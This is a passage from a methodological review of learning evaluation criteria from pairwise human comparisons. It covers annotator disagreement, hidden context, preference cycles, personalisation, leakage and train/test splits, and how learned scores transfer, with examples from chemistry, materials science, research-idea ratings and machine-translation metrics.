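Low agreement can come from carelessness or from a different but consistent view. On the 200 pairs that ten experts judged in that study, two experts agreed 86.5% of the time on average. An expert who guessed on 32% of pairs would then agree with a typical colleague 74.8% of the time, as would one who never guessed but reliably took the opposite view on 16% of pairs. Given enough comparisons, a 75% threshold would probably exclude both, although the dissenting expert might have noticed something the others missed.

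Juries face the same problem. In *Fairness Trade-offs in Expert Evaluation*, Borowiecki and Law (2026) recall the 1980 Chopin piano competition in Warsaw, where Ivo Pogorelich's unconventional playing divided the jury. He was eliminated before the final, and the juror Martha Argerich resigned in protest. Borowiecki and Law argue that sincere minority judgement and strategic scoring can produce the same pattern of scores. A rule that removes outlying scores may therefore suppress legitimate dissent as well as manipulation.

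Repeating questions can distinguish experts who guess from those who consistently disagree with others. An expert who guesses on 32% of pairs will change about 16% of their answers when asked again, while one who reliably disagrees with others will give the same answers. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) uses this method for judgements of how robots should behave. Participants repeat 20 of 1,800 scenarios, and those who give more stable answers receive more weight, whether or not other people agree with them.

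With 20 repeats, the guesser would contradict only about three answers on average, so the weights will be rough. Anyone who always clicks on the left or deliberately tries to influence the result also gets more weight. Questions with an obvious answer can catch some careless annotators without penalising unusual opinions. The similarity study included pairs of identical answers for this purpose. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

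### Preferences that depend on unrecorded context

Careful annotators can disagree because their circumstances differ. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US scheme for low-income students. A score fitted to everyone's choices is therefore higher for answers that omit the grant, although the information is very valuable to the minority who need it.

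Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value when an answer mentions a grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it then gains users an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But 80% of users choose the answer without it, so the Bradley–Terry model scores that answer 1.39 higher.

If low-income users gained only 2 units instead of 10, mentioning the grant would bring an average loss of 0.4, yet everybody would make the same choices as before, so the two cases cannot be distinguished from the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also caution that average value is not always the right goal, because it can give great influence to people with extreme preferences.

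If annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model's fitted scores rank items by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an item wins against the others. The ranking of two items can then depend on a third item.

Suppose 60% of hydrologists rank three forecasts in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If they compare only A and B, A comes first. With C included, A wins 60% of its comparisons against each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B comes first. The fitted scores put B about 0.3 ahead, which implies that 58% of hydrologists would choose B over A, although only 40% do.

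Annotators who understand this can exploit it. If the hydrologists who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A comes first again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each item instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, without telling the model which standard applied to which pair. Differences between answers explained 89% of the estimated variation in scores when they trained the model on the helpfulness half, 77% when they trained it on the harmlessness half, and only 53% when they trained it on both. The lower figure for the combined data was a sign that the model lacked information that affected the judgements, but the method could not identify what that information was.

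The ranges also helped choose safer answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary score trained on the combined data ranked the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Ranking answers by the low end of their range cut this to 20.3% with one version of the method and 13.4% with another. Accuracy at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts fell from 68.2% to about 66%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* also estimates a spread for each answer, training on the share of annotators who preferred it instead of only the majority's choice.

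### Preferences that run in a circle

A group's choices may not fit any ranking, even if every member is consistent. Suppose three hydrologists rank three forecasts, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this pattern a Condorcet cycle. As with one annotator's circular choices, no single score can represent it. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three forecasts the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although the hydrologists split two to one on each.

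Replacing people with several fixed metrics does not prevent cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compares pairs of language models by a vote across metrics, and finds that cycles are widespread when accuracy is combined with measures of efficiency such as running time.

Analysts can check whether a score fits before relying on it. If it does, A's lead over B and B's lead over C, measured in log-odds, must add up to A's lead over C. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) gives a statistical test for a cyclic component that breaks this rule. Such a component can be present without a full cycle. Suppose A leads B by 1.5, B leads C by 1.5, and A leads C by only 1.5 instead of 3. The order is clearly A, B, C, but no three scores reproduce those leads. The closest are 2, 1 and 0, which miss each lead by 0.5.

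### Methods without a single score

One response to a cycle is to choose a mix of items. A maximal lottery, also called a von Neumann winner, assigns probabilities to the items so that a random draw wins at least half its comparisons with any rival. For the three hydrologists, each forecast gets a probability of one third. A laboratory could use such a mix to divide its tests between several molecules, but a mix is less helpful to a river authority that has to issue one forecast.

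Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2020), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, point out that people may prefer a mix of options to any single option in it. Their example is two driving policies for an autonomous car, one designed for comfort and the other for speed. 60% of people prefer the comfortable policy to the fast one. If people judged a half-and-half mix by averaging, only 45% would prefer it to the comfortable policy. Yet a majority prefers the mix to either policy, perhaps because it is acceptable on both comfort and speed.

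Bhatia and colleagues therefore ask people to compare policies on each criterion separately, and look for the mix of policies that comes closest to a target, such as winning at least 40% of comparisons on both comfort and speed against any alternative. Suppose 90% of people find the first policy more comfortable and 90% find the second one faster. The comfortable policy alone wins only 10% of comparisons on speed, 30 points below the target. A half-and-half mix wins at least 30% on both criteria, so it misses by only 10 points. In a user study with simulated driving, mixes chosen this way did better on people's overall preferences than the von Neumann winner. Somebody still has to choose the target, and different targets lead to different mixes.

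The best mix may also depend on the task. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) presents NashEval, which learns a mix for each context, such as a prompt or a type of user. It reports every item with a positive probability as a winner, and a user can then choose among the winners by cost or other criteria. In simulations with a single voter, whose preferences cannot form a cycle, NashEval did about as well as a comparable Bradley–Terry model, but it did better with three or five voters.

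The gains on more realistic data varied. Ma and colleagues measured the margin, in share of votes, by which a method's choice could lose to its strongest rival. For five driving programs, the average margin was 0.066 with NashEval and 0.099 with the best Bradley–Terry version. For ten language models answering 8,742 prompts, the figures were much closer, at 0.380 and 0.395.

NashEval was also poor at identifying the correct set of winning language models, with an F1 score of 0.300 against 0.274 for the same Bradley–Terry version. Another Bradley–Terry version beat it very slightly in a direct comparison on this data. Only three judges supplied the preferences in each test, so a large and varied group of people might give different results. But the evidence so far shows little benefit from giving up a single score when choosing between language models.

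### Learning one researcher's taste

Whether an annotator's idiosyncrasy is a flaw depends on what the learned criterion is for. A funding panel may want to average out its members' personal tastes, but a tool that suggests projects to one researcher should learn that researcher's taste. General reward models seem poorly suited to the second use. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 of them on 1,097 tasks covering diverse preferences, and even the best picked the right answer only 49% of the time.

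In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn individual taste from very few comparisons. A language model first scores research proposals on six criteria, including novelty, importance and generality. A shared model then weighs these scores to predict which of two proposals is better. Three language models that had also seen later evidence, such as citations, provided its training labels.

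To personalise the result, the system adjusts the weights using 15 of a researcher's own comparisons. It can also add rules that apply only to certain kinds of proposal. Fifteen comparisons could easily produce spurious rules, so the system tests each rule by predicting each comparison from the other 14. It keeps a rule only if the rule corrects at least one wrong prediction without making any correct prediction wrong.

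Fan and colleagues tested the method on seven researchers in quantum algorithms, using ten further comparisons from each. A prediction counted as correct only if it stayed the same when the proposals swapped places, and comparisons the researcher felt sure about counted for more. The personalised system scored 0.693, compared with 0.642 for the best of eight competing methods.

Most of that success came from the shared model, which scored 0.680 without any of the researcher's own choices. Adjusting the weights did not help, and the personal rules added 0.013, or about one of the 70 test comparisons. The choice of shared model mattered much more. With the same personalisation, four different shared models produced final scores from 0.583 to 0.693. Personal data may help more when the shared model is weaker. In a test with a smaller language model, 15 comparisons raised the score from 0.538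 to 0.613.

Averages can hide differences between researchers. Two of them judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five. A shared model must be wrong about one of the two researchers on each of those five pairs. The personalised system predicted both researchers' choices correctly on three of the five. With personalisation, the number of correct predictions over all ten pairs rose from four to eight for one researcher but fell from seven to six for the other. Each researcher made all 25 choices in one sitting, so it is unclear how many of the disagreements would remain if they repeated the task a week later.

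In a second study, 20 researchers from several fields used the system to explore possible projects. They saw proposals from two rankings, one from the personalised system and one from a language model given the researcher's earlier interactions, without being told which was which. When the rankings disagreed and researchers engaged more with one proposal than the other, they favoured the personalised system's choice 68% of the time. Engagement meant opening, editing or adopting a proposal, so the study did not measure whether the projects were good. It also did not compare the personalised ranking with the shared model's, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from learning individual taste.

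## When a learned criterion holds for new cases

A fitted score is useful mainly for results that nobody has compared, and these can differ from the training data in several ways. Suppose hydrologists have compared forecasts that physical models made for rain-fed rivers, and a team has fitted a score to their choices.

The easiest new case is a new pair of known items, such as two forecasts that hydrologists have judged but never against each other, because the score only has to place each forecast correctly. A new item, such as a forecast for another year on the same rivers, is harder because the score must reflect which features of a forecast people value. The criterion holds in a new subject area, such as snow-fed rivers, only if people also weigh those features the same way there. A newer generation of systems, such as neural networks in place of physical models, may make errors unlike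 any in the training data.

One application can combine several of these changes. It may also involve new annotators, and researchers can test whether the criterion holds for them by using judgements from people absent from the training data. Success on an easy kind of case is weak evidence of success on a harder one, so a reported accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which kind the test contained.

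### Splitting by pair and splitting by item

Suppose annotators judge all 4,950 possible pairs of 100 items, and the analyst puts a random 80% of the pairs into the training set and the rest into the test set. Each item is in 99 pairs, and the chance that all 99 land in the test set is 0.2⁹⁹, which is practically zero. Even an item with only ten comparisons would have about a one in ten million chance of missing the training set. The test set therefore consists almost entirely of new pairs of items that also appear in the training set.

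A list of 100 numbers, one per item, can do very well on such a test. The list doesn't explain why one item is better than another, and it has no number for a 101st item. A large network can do much the same by learning to recognise each item and recall its place in the ranking. Its accuracy would be very high on a random split but could fall to chance on new items.

To test on new items, the analyst has to divide the items before forming pairs. Splitting 100 items into 80 for training and 20 for testing leaves 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 training pairs and 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 test pairs. The analyst drops the other 1,600 pairs, each of which joins a training item to a test item, because training on them would reveal how good the test items are and testing on them would mix known items with new ones.

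That discards almost a third of the annotators' work. The analyst can recover some of it by reporting accuracy on the mixed pairs separately, since comparing a new item with a known one is a common task. For example, a chemist may want to know whether a new molecule beats the current best. The analyst would waste even less work by dividing the items before collecting any choices and asking only for comparisons within each part.

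The 190 test pairs also contain less information than 190 separate trials would. Each test item appears in 19 of them, so a single odd item can change the accuracy by up to ten percentage points. Using each fifth of the items once as the test set gives 950 test pairs that cover all 100 items.

Splitting by item may still make the test too easy, because items are often related. Forecasts from one model share its faults, and molecules from one project often share a core structure, so a new item from the same model or project is much like those in the training set. To test the score on new subject areas, researchers have to hold out whole rivers or whole chemical families. To test it on newer systems, they have to train it on older systems and test it on later ones, because a random split would train it on some systems that are newer than those in the test.

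### A solvent recommender that looked almost perfect

*When high accuracy misleads in literature-derived machine learning*, a chemistry study, shows how several flaws in a test can add up. Faraji, Mendez-Perez and colleagues (2026) tried to recommend deep eutectic solvents, liquid mixtures that chemists use to extract pesticide residues from samples. Their labels came from published measurements rather than people's choices, but the same flaws can occur in studies of human comparisons.

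The data covered 757 experiments from 94 publications. The researchers sorted the experiments into 626 groups, each covering the solvents that one publication had tried on one pesticide. The best solvent in a group was the one that recovered the most pesticide. An ordinary classifier predicted whether each solvent was the best in its group. A hybrid version added a second component that learned from the differences between pairs of solvents in the same group.

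In the original version, those pairwise differences included the amount of pesticide recovered, which defined the best solvent, and two other results that a chemist knows only after running the experiment. Researchers call it leakage when information about the answer gets into a model's input this way. When Faraji and colleagues removed these variables and rebuilt the method, the earlier gains disappeared.

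Splitting the data at random was a second problem, because experiments from one publication share a laboratory, a procedure and often a pesticide, so a model can score better by recognising the publication. Faraji and colleagues found that this strongly inflated performance. When they held out whole publications, three standard classifiers reached an average AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5.

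Even with clean inputs and a clean split, the choice of groups could make the results look far too good. The table shows how often each method put the best solvent first:

| | All 119 held-out groups | 8 groups with at least two comparable solvents | 6 groups with at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 95.1% | 27.3% | 19.3% |
| Classifier alone | 98.3% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Hybrid with pairwise learning | 97.5% | 62.5% | 50.0% |

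More than half of the held-out groups contained only one solvent, which any method ranks first. That is why a random order succeeds 95% of the time. The hybrid's 97.5% is therefore a very poor measure of its ability to choose between solvents.

The eight groups with a real choice are more informative, but there are very few of them. The classifier found the best solvent in six and the hybrid in five, so the gap of 12.5 points comes from one group. The classifier seems to have learned something, since a random order would find the best solvent in about two. It remains unclear whether pairwise learning helps or hurts. By the researchers' own measure, only 21 of the 626 groups had a meaningful contest, so the pairwise component had very little to learn from.

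Human comparisons can hide the same problem. Reporting the scores of a random order and a simple fixed metric on the same pairs shows whether most pairs were easy.

### Predicting which crystals can be made

When Okabe and colleagues reused the method from their flat-band work to score whether a crystal can be made in a laboratory, they split their items more carefully. The labels came from a database of experimental reports, not from people. In each pair, one crystal had been made and reported, and the other existed only as a calculation. Both had the same number of atoms, as in the flat-band pairs.

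Okabe and colleagues split the crystals' compositions (their elements and the proportions of each) 80/20 into training and test sets before forming any pairs, so no composition appeared in both. This gave 12,248 training pairs and 2,989 test pairs. They compared the learned score with three simpler methods. The first used the composition alone. The second ranked the more stable crystal higher, meaning the one whose calculated energy is closer to that of the most stable arrangement of the same elements. The third ranked the more symmetrical crystal higher.

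| | Unseen compositions (2,989 pairs) | Two structures of one composition (690 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned score | 0.868 | 0.671 |
| More stable crystal | 0.744 | 0.696 |
| Composition alone | 0.682 | 0.488 |
| More symmetrical crystal | 0.575 | 0.633 |

On unseen compositions, the learned score was 12 percentage points more accurate than the stability rule and 19 points more accurate than composition alone, so it evidently reflects information about new items that neither of the other two captures.

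The right-hand column comes from a harder test in Supplementary Note S5, where both structures in each pair have the same composition, as diamond and graphite do. Composition can't help here, and the learned score loses its lead. It was 2.5 points behind the stability rule, with a 95% interval from 7.1 points behind to 2.2 points ahead, so the test doesn't show which is better.

A team choosing among many different compounds therefore has good reason to use the learned score. A team that wants to know which arrangement of the same atoms can be made would probably do as well with the stability rule, which needs no training. The training data may partly explain this. Okabe and colleagues withheld every composition with more than one structure, so the network was never trained on pairs that differed only in structure. Training on such pairs might help, but it would leave a smaller test set.

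A new composition can still closely resemble an old one, because many crystals share an arrangement of atoms and differ only in which elements fill it. The learned score did better when the calculated crystal had an arrangement not found among laboratory-made crystals (0.906) than when the arrangement was familiar (0.844), the opposite of what we would expect if it relied on recognising familiar arrangements. But the pairs with unfamiliar arrangements were also easier for the stability rule, which rose from 0.700 to 0.817. The learned score still beat the rule on those pairs, though its lead narrowed from 14.4 points to 8.9.

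The same note reports that CSLLM, a published classifier built on a large language model, wrongly accepts fewer than 2% of the impossible crystals in its own benchmark. But on 360 of the pairs with unseen compositions, it accepted 55% of the crystals that existed only as calculations. The benchmark's impossible crystals were easy to reject because they were very unlikely to be makeable, according to another learned score. Some of the 55% may not be errors, since a calculated crystal may be makeable but not yet made.

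That doubt also applies to the learned score. Its labels record which crystals laboratories had made by a certain date, which depends on what chemists found interesting as well as on what can be made. A stricter test would be to train on reports up to a given year and predict which crystals laboratories make later. That would also be closer to how a materials team would use the score.

### Scientists judging research ideas

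Human judgement of new items is harder to predict. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists who had recently posted preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry or social science. Language models proposed hypotheses from the background and open question of each scientist's preprint, and the scientist rated five of them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility and probability of being true.

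Bao and colleagues then turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons. They compared only ideas rated by the same scientist and left out ties. Five ideas give ten pairs, but the researchers kept only four, pairing the first idea with the second, the second with the third, and so on. The other six follow from these, since someone who rates A above B and B above C must rate A above C.

Adding the inferable pairs made the model much worse. Its accuracy rose to about 90% on the training pairs but fell below 60% on new ones. The added pairs contain no new ideas or judgements, but they repeat the same five ideas more often. Each idea appears four times in the full set of ten pairs, compared with an average of 1.6 times in the original four, and the network apparently learned to recognise the ideas.

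Neighbouring pairs still share an idea, so all the pairs from one scientist have to go on the same side of the split for a test to contain only new items. Bao and colleagues tested their models on ratings they had kept out of every training set.

The model for biology predicted 69% of choices about novelty, 62% about feasibility and 67% about probability. The model for social science reached 64%, 62% and 67% on the same three criteria. Three leading general reward models scored between 47% and 55%, which is roughly chance. A criterion learned from everyday chatbot answers therefore did not transfer to scientists' judgements of hypotheses.

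The comparison with general language models is less clear. Bao and colleagues asked three models from 2025 to score each idea, and the models' accuracy ranged from 30% to 55%. Figures far below 50% suggest a problem with the test, because the models often gave both ideas the same middling score, which can never match a human preference. When the researchers asked directly which idea was better, accuracy rose to between 53% and 61%. The trained models still did better, but by a much smaller margin. The direct answers also changed when the two ideas were swapped or the question was reworded, so they are not a reliable substitute.

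Bao and colleagues trained one joint model on all four fields and a separate model for each, to see whether fields differ in their standards. In biology, the separate model was better on every quality, for example by 69% to 63% on novelty. In chemistry, the joint model was better on every quality, for example by 59% to 48% on feasibility. The separate model was slightly better in social science, and results were mixed in medicine.

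Bao and colleagues' explanation is that a field with enough ratings benefits from its own model, while a field with few does better with a model that also uses ratings from the other fields. This explanation fits biology, which supplied 68% of the original papers, and chemistry, which supplied 3%. It fits the other two fields less well, because medicine supplied 20% of the papers and social science only 9%.

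None of these results shows what happens in a new field, because nobody tested the biology model on chemistry or left a field out of the joint model. The chemistry result comes closest, because so little of the joint model's training data came from chemistry that judgements in other fields probably helped it there. Training a model on three fields and testing it on the fourth would answer the question directly. Leaving ideas from some of the 26 language models out of training, then testing on those ideas, would show whether the score works on ideas from newer systems.

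The learned models also received the scientist's own hypotheses as input, which would be unavailable in many applications. Scientists in the study rated ideas that resembled their own as more feasible and more probable, but less novel. A model could therefore predict many choices by measuring how close each idea is to the scientist's own. That would be a real pattern in people's judgements, but a funding agency could not use it to rank proposals on their merits.

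The trained models' 69% is higher than the agreement between human reviewers measured by Bao and colleagues. In reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, two reviewers preferred the same one of two papers 61.0% of the time. But the tasks are too different to conclude that the models judge ideas better than a human colleague would, since the reviewers judged other people's finished papers and the scientists judged short hypotheses derived from their own work. A second expert's ratings of the same ideas would be a proper benchmark, and repeated ratings by the same scientists would show how much of the remaining 31% is predictable.

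### Translation metrics and newer systems

Machine translation has the longest record of testing learned scores on new material. Each year, researchers at WMT, a conference that runs translation competitions, collect human judgements of new translations and check how well automatic evaluators match them. The learned evaluators are mostly trained on ratings rather than pairwise choices, but they too are used on texts, languages and translation systems that keep changing.

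Around 2022 and 2023, metrics trained on human ratings were winning these contests, and the organisers described them as robust across domains. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) challenged that claim with biomedical texts. On these texts, the trained metrics lost much more of their agreement with human judgements than did formulas that compare words with a human translation. They also lost more than metrics that use a pretrained language model without training on human ratings. So the training on ratings, rather than the underlying network, seemed to make the metrics less reliable on unfamiliar texts.

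The next year's contest changed several things at once. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe texts chosen to be difficult, longer passages and 16 language pairs, many of them new. For the 14 pairs with a human reference translation, the results included these:

| Evaluator | How it works | Single passages | Whole systems | Whole systems, without those likely to have been tuned on metrics |
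|---|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Compares meanings of words with the reference | 0.558 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF | Counts character sequences shared with the reference | 0.554 | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET22 | Network trained on human ratings, mainly from 2017 to 2019 | 0.539 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | Larger network trained on human ratings from 2015 to 2023 | 0.539 | 0.727 | 0.749 |
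| GPT-4.1 | General language model asked for a score, without the reference | 0.489 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

The figures for single passages are the share of translation pairs on which the evaluator and a person agreed that one translation was better or that the two were equal. The figures for whole systems measure how closely the evaluator matched people on which translation system was better and how certain the difference was.

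On single passages, the trained metrics scored slightly below chrF, an untrained formula from 2015. The gap is less than two points, but in recent years the trained metrics had ranked higher. MetricX-25, which has more recent training data, did no better than COMET22. GPT-4.1 was the best of these evaluators at ranking systems but the worst at ranking single passages, where it fell just below a control metric (0.494) that uses only the translation.

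The last column helps explain why COMET22 ranked systems so poorly. Some developers now train their translation systems with such metrics, which risks overoptimisation. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems likely to have been tuned this way, COMET22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 while chrF hardly moved, closing four fifths of the gap between them. The omitted systems may also differ in other ways, but metrics that developers seldom tune against changed little. A successful learned score can thus become less reliable on newer systems because developers have used it to build them.

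Tuning can't explain everything, and Lavie and colleagues did not isolate the effects of harder texts, longer passages and new languages. They also found that formulas such as chrF depend heavily on the reference translation. chrF's agreement with human judgements of whole systems was 0.152 lower for the language pairs with the worst references than for those with the best, compared with a drop of 0.043 for COMET22. The old formulas cope with new material partly because a professional translator supplies a new reference for every passage, so they lose that advantage where nobody can afford a translator.

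Some newer systems also made a new type of error, writing Serbian in Latin script when asked for Cyrillic. Annotators gave these translations very low scores. Lavie and colleagues used F1 to measure how well evaluators could pick out the worst translations. For Serbian, a second human annotator scored 0.86, Claude 4 scored 0.73, COMET22 0.42 and chrF 0.17. Each automatic evaluator used the cut-off that suited it best.

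By 2026, evaluators based on language models had moved further ahead. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, gives results for eight translation directions from that year's contest. All the evaluators based on language models clearly beat chrF, COMET22 and xCOMET, another trained metric. The best entrant scored 0.924 at ranking whole systems. TransRubric, a rubric-based language-model judge that the Hy-MT3 team developed for its own evaluations, scored 0.920. The languages and the measure for single passages had changed since 2025, so the figures don't show how much the evaluators improved.

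These results are encouraging for automatic evaluation but less so for criteria learned only from human ratings. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 led the ranking of systems, though neither was trained on translation ratings for the task. A general model with clear instructions may handle new languages and errors better than a smaller network fitted to old judgements. The opposite was true for research ideas, perhaps because far more is written about what makes a good translation than about what makes a biologist find a hypothesis promising.

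### What transfer depends on

A small example shows why a score can pass every test on familiar material and still fail on new material. Suppose a hydrologist's latent score for a forecast is $-E - 3P$, where $E$ and $P$ are again the overall and peak errors. On the rivers in the training data, every extra unit of overall error comes with two extra units of peak error. One forecast's advantage over another is then

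$$-\Delta E - 3\,(2\,\Delta E) = -7\,\Delta E$$

A score of $-7E$, which ignores the peak, predicts the hydrologist's choices on these rivers well. Neither splitting by item nor holding out whole rivers of the same kind would expose the omission.

On a snow-fed river, forecast X has an overall error one unit lower than forecast Y but a peak error one unit higher. The hydrologist's score for X is 2 lower than for Y, so the hydrologist has an 88% chance of choosing Y. The learned score for X is 7 higher, which predicts a 99.9% chance of choosing X. The scores disagree because the two errors never varied separately in the training data, not because the hydrologist's standards changed.

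Transfer therefore requires training items in which the important qualities vary separately, inputs that record those qualities, and people who weigh them the same way in the new area. It also requires that nobody has shaped the new items to exploit the score's mistakes. The evidence for these and related conditions is uneven:

| Condition | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Extra comparisons bring new items or judgements, not repeats | Inferable pairs pushed accuracy on new ideas below 60% (Bao and colleagues) | Shown by experiment, in one study |
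| New items resemble those in the training data | Trained translation metrics did much worse on biomedical texts | Shown by experiment |
| The clues that worked in training still distinguish the new items | The lead over the stability rule vanished when composition was equal (Okabe and colleagues) | Shown by experiment |
| Developers have not tuned the new systems to the score | COMET22 improved when such systems were left out (Lavie and colleagues) | Supported by a comparison, not a controlled experiment |
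| The inputs record what decides quality | Solvent data lacked acidity, temperature and water content (Faraji and colleagues) | Only argued |
| People weigh qualities the same way in the new area | The joint model beat the chemistry model on chemistry | Mostly argued, with indirect support |
| The standard stays the same over time | Scientific communities keep revising what counts as novel or feasible (Bao and colleagues) | Only argued |

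The conditions about the items being judged have better support than those about the people judging them, partly because they are easier to test. A researcher can hold out a family of crystals in an afternoon, but finding out whether biologists and chemists give feasibility the same weight requires asking both groups about comparable ideas. Changes in standards take years to observe.

Some conditions also conflict. A team may collect all its comparisons from one river basin so that they resemble future cases, but it needs forecasts from many basins if the qualities are to vary separately. The better choice depends on how widely the score will be used. Narrow training data may be enough for a single basin, as the biology model's advantage in its own field suggests.

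A team can check most of these conditions by collecting a few fresh comparisons in the new area before relying on the score. Fifty pairs made from 100 new items are enough to tell a useful score from guessing. For example, if the score predicts 35 of the 50 choices, the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 57% to 83%. Fifty pairs are too few to detect a drop in accuracy from 75% to 70%. Applying a fixed metric to the same pairs takes almost no extra work and would reveal a case like COMET22's, in which a simple formula now outperforms the learned score.
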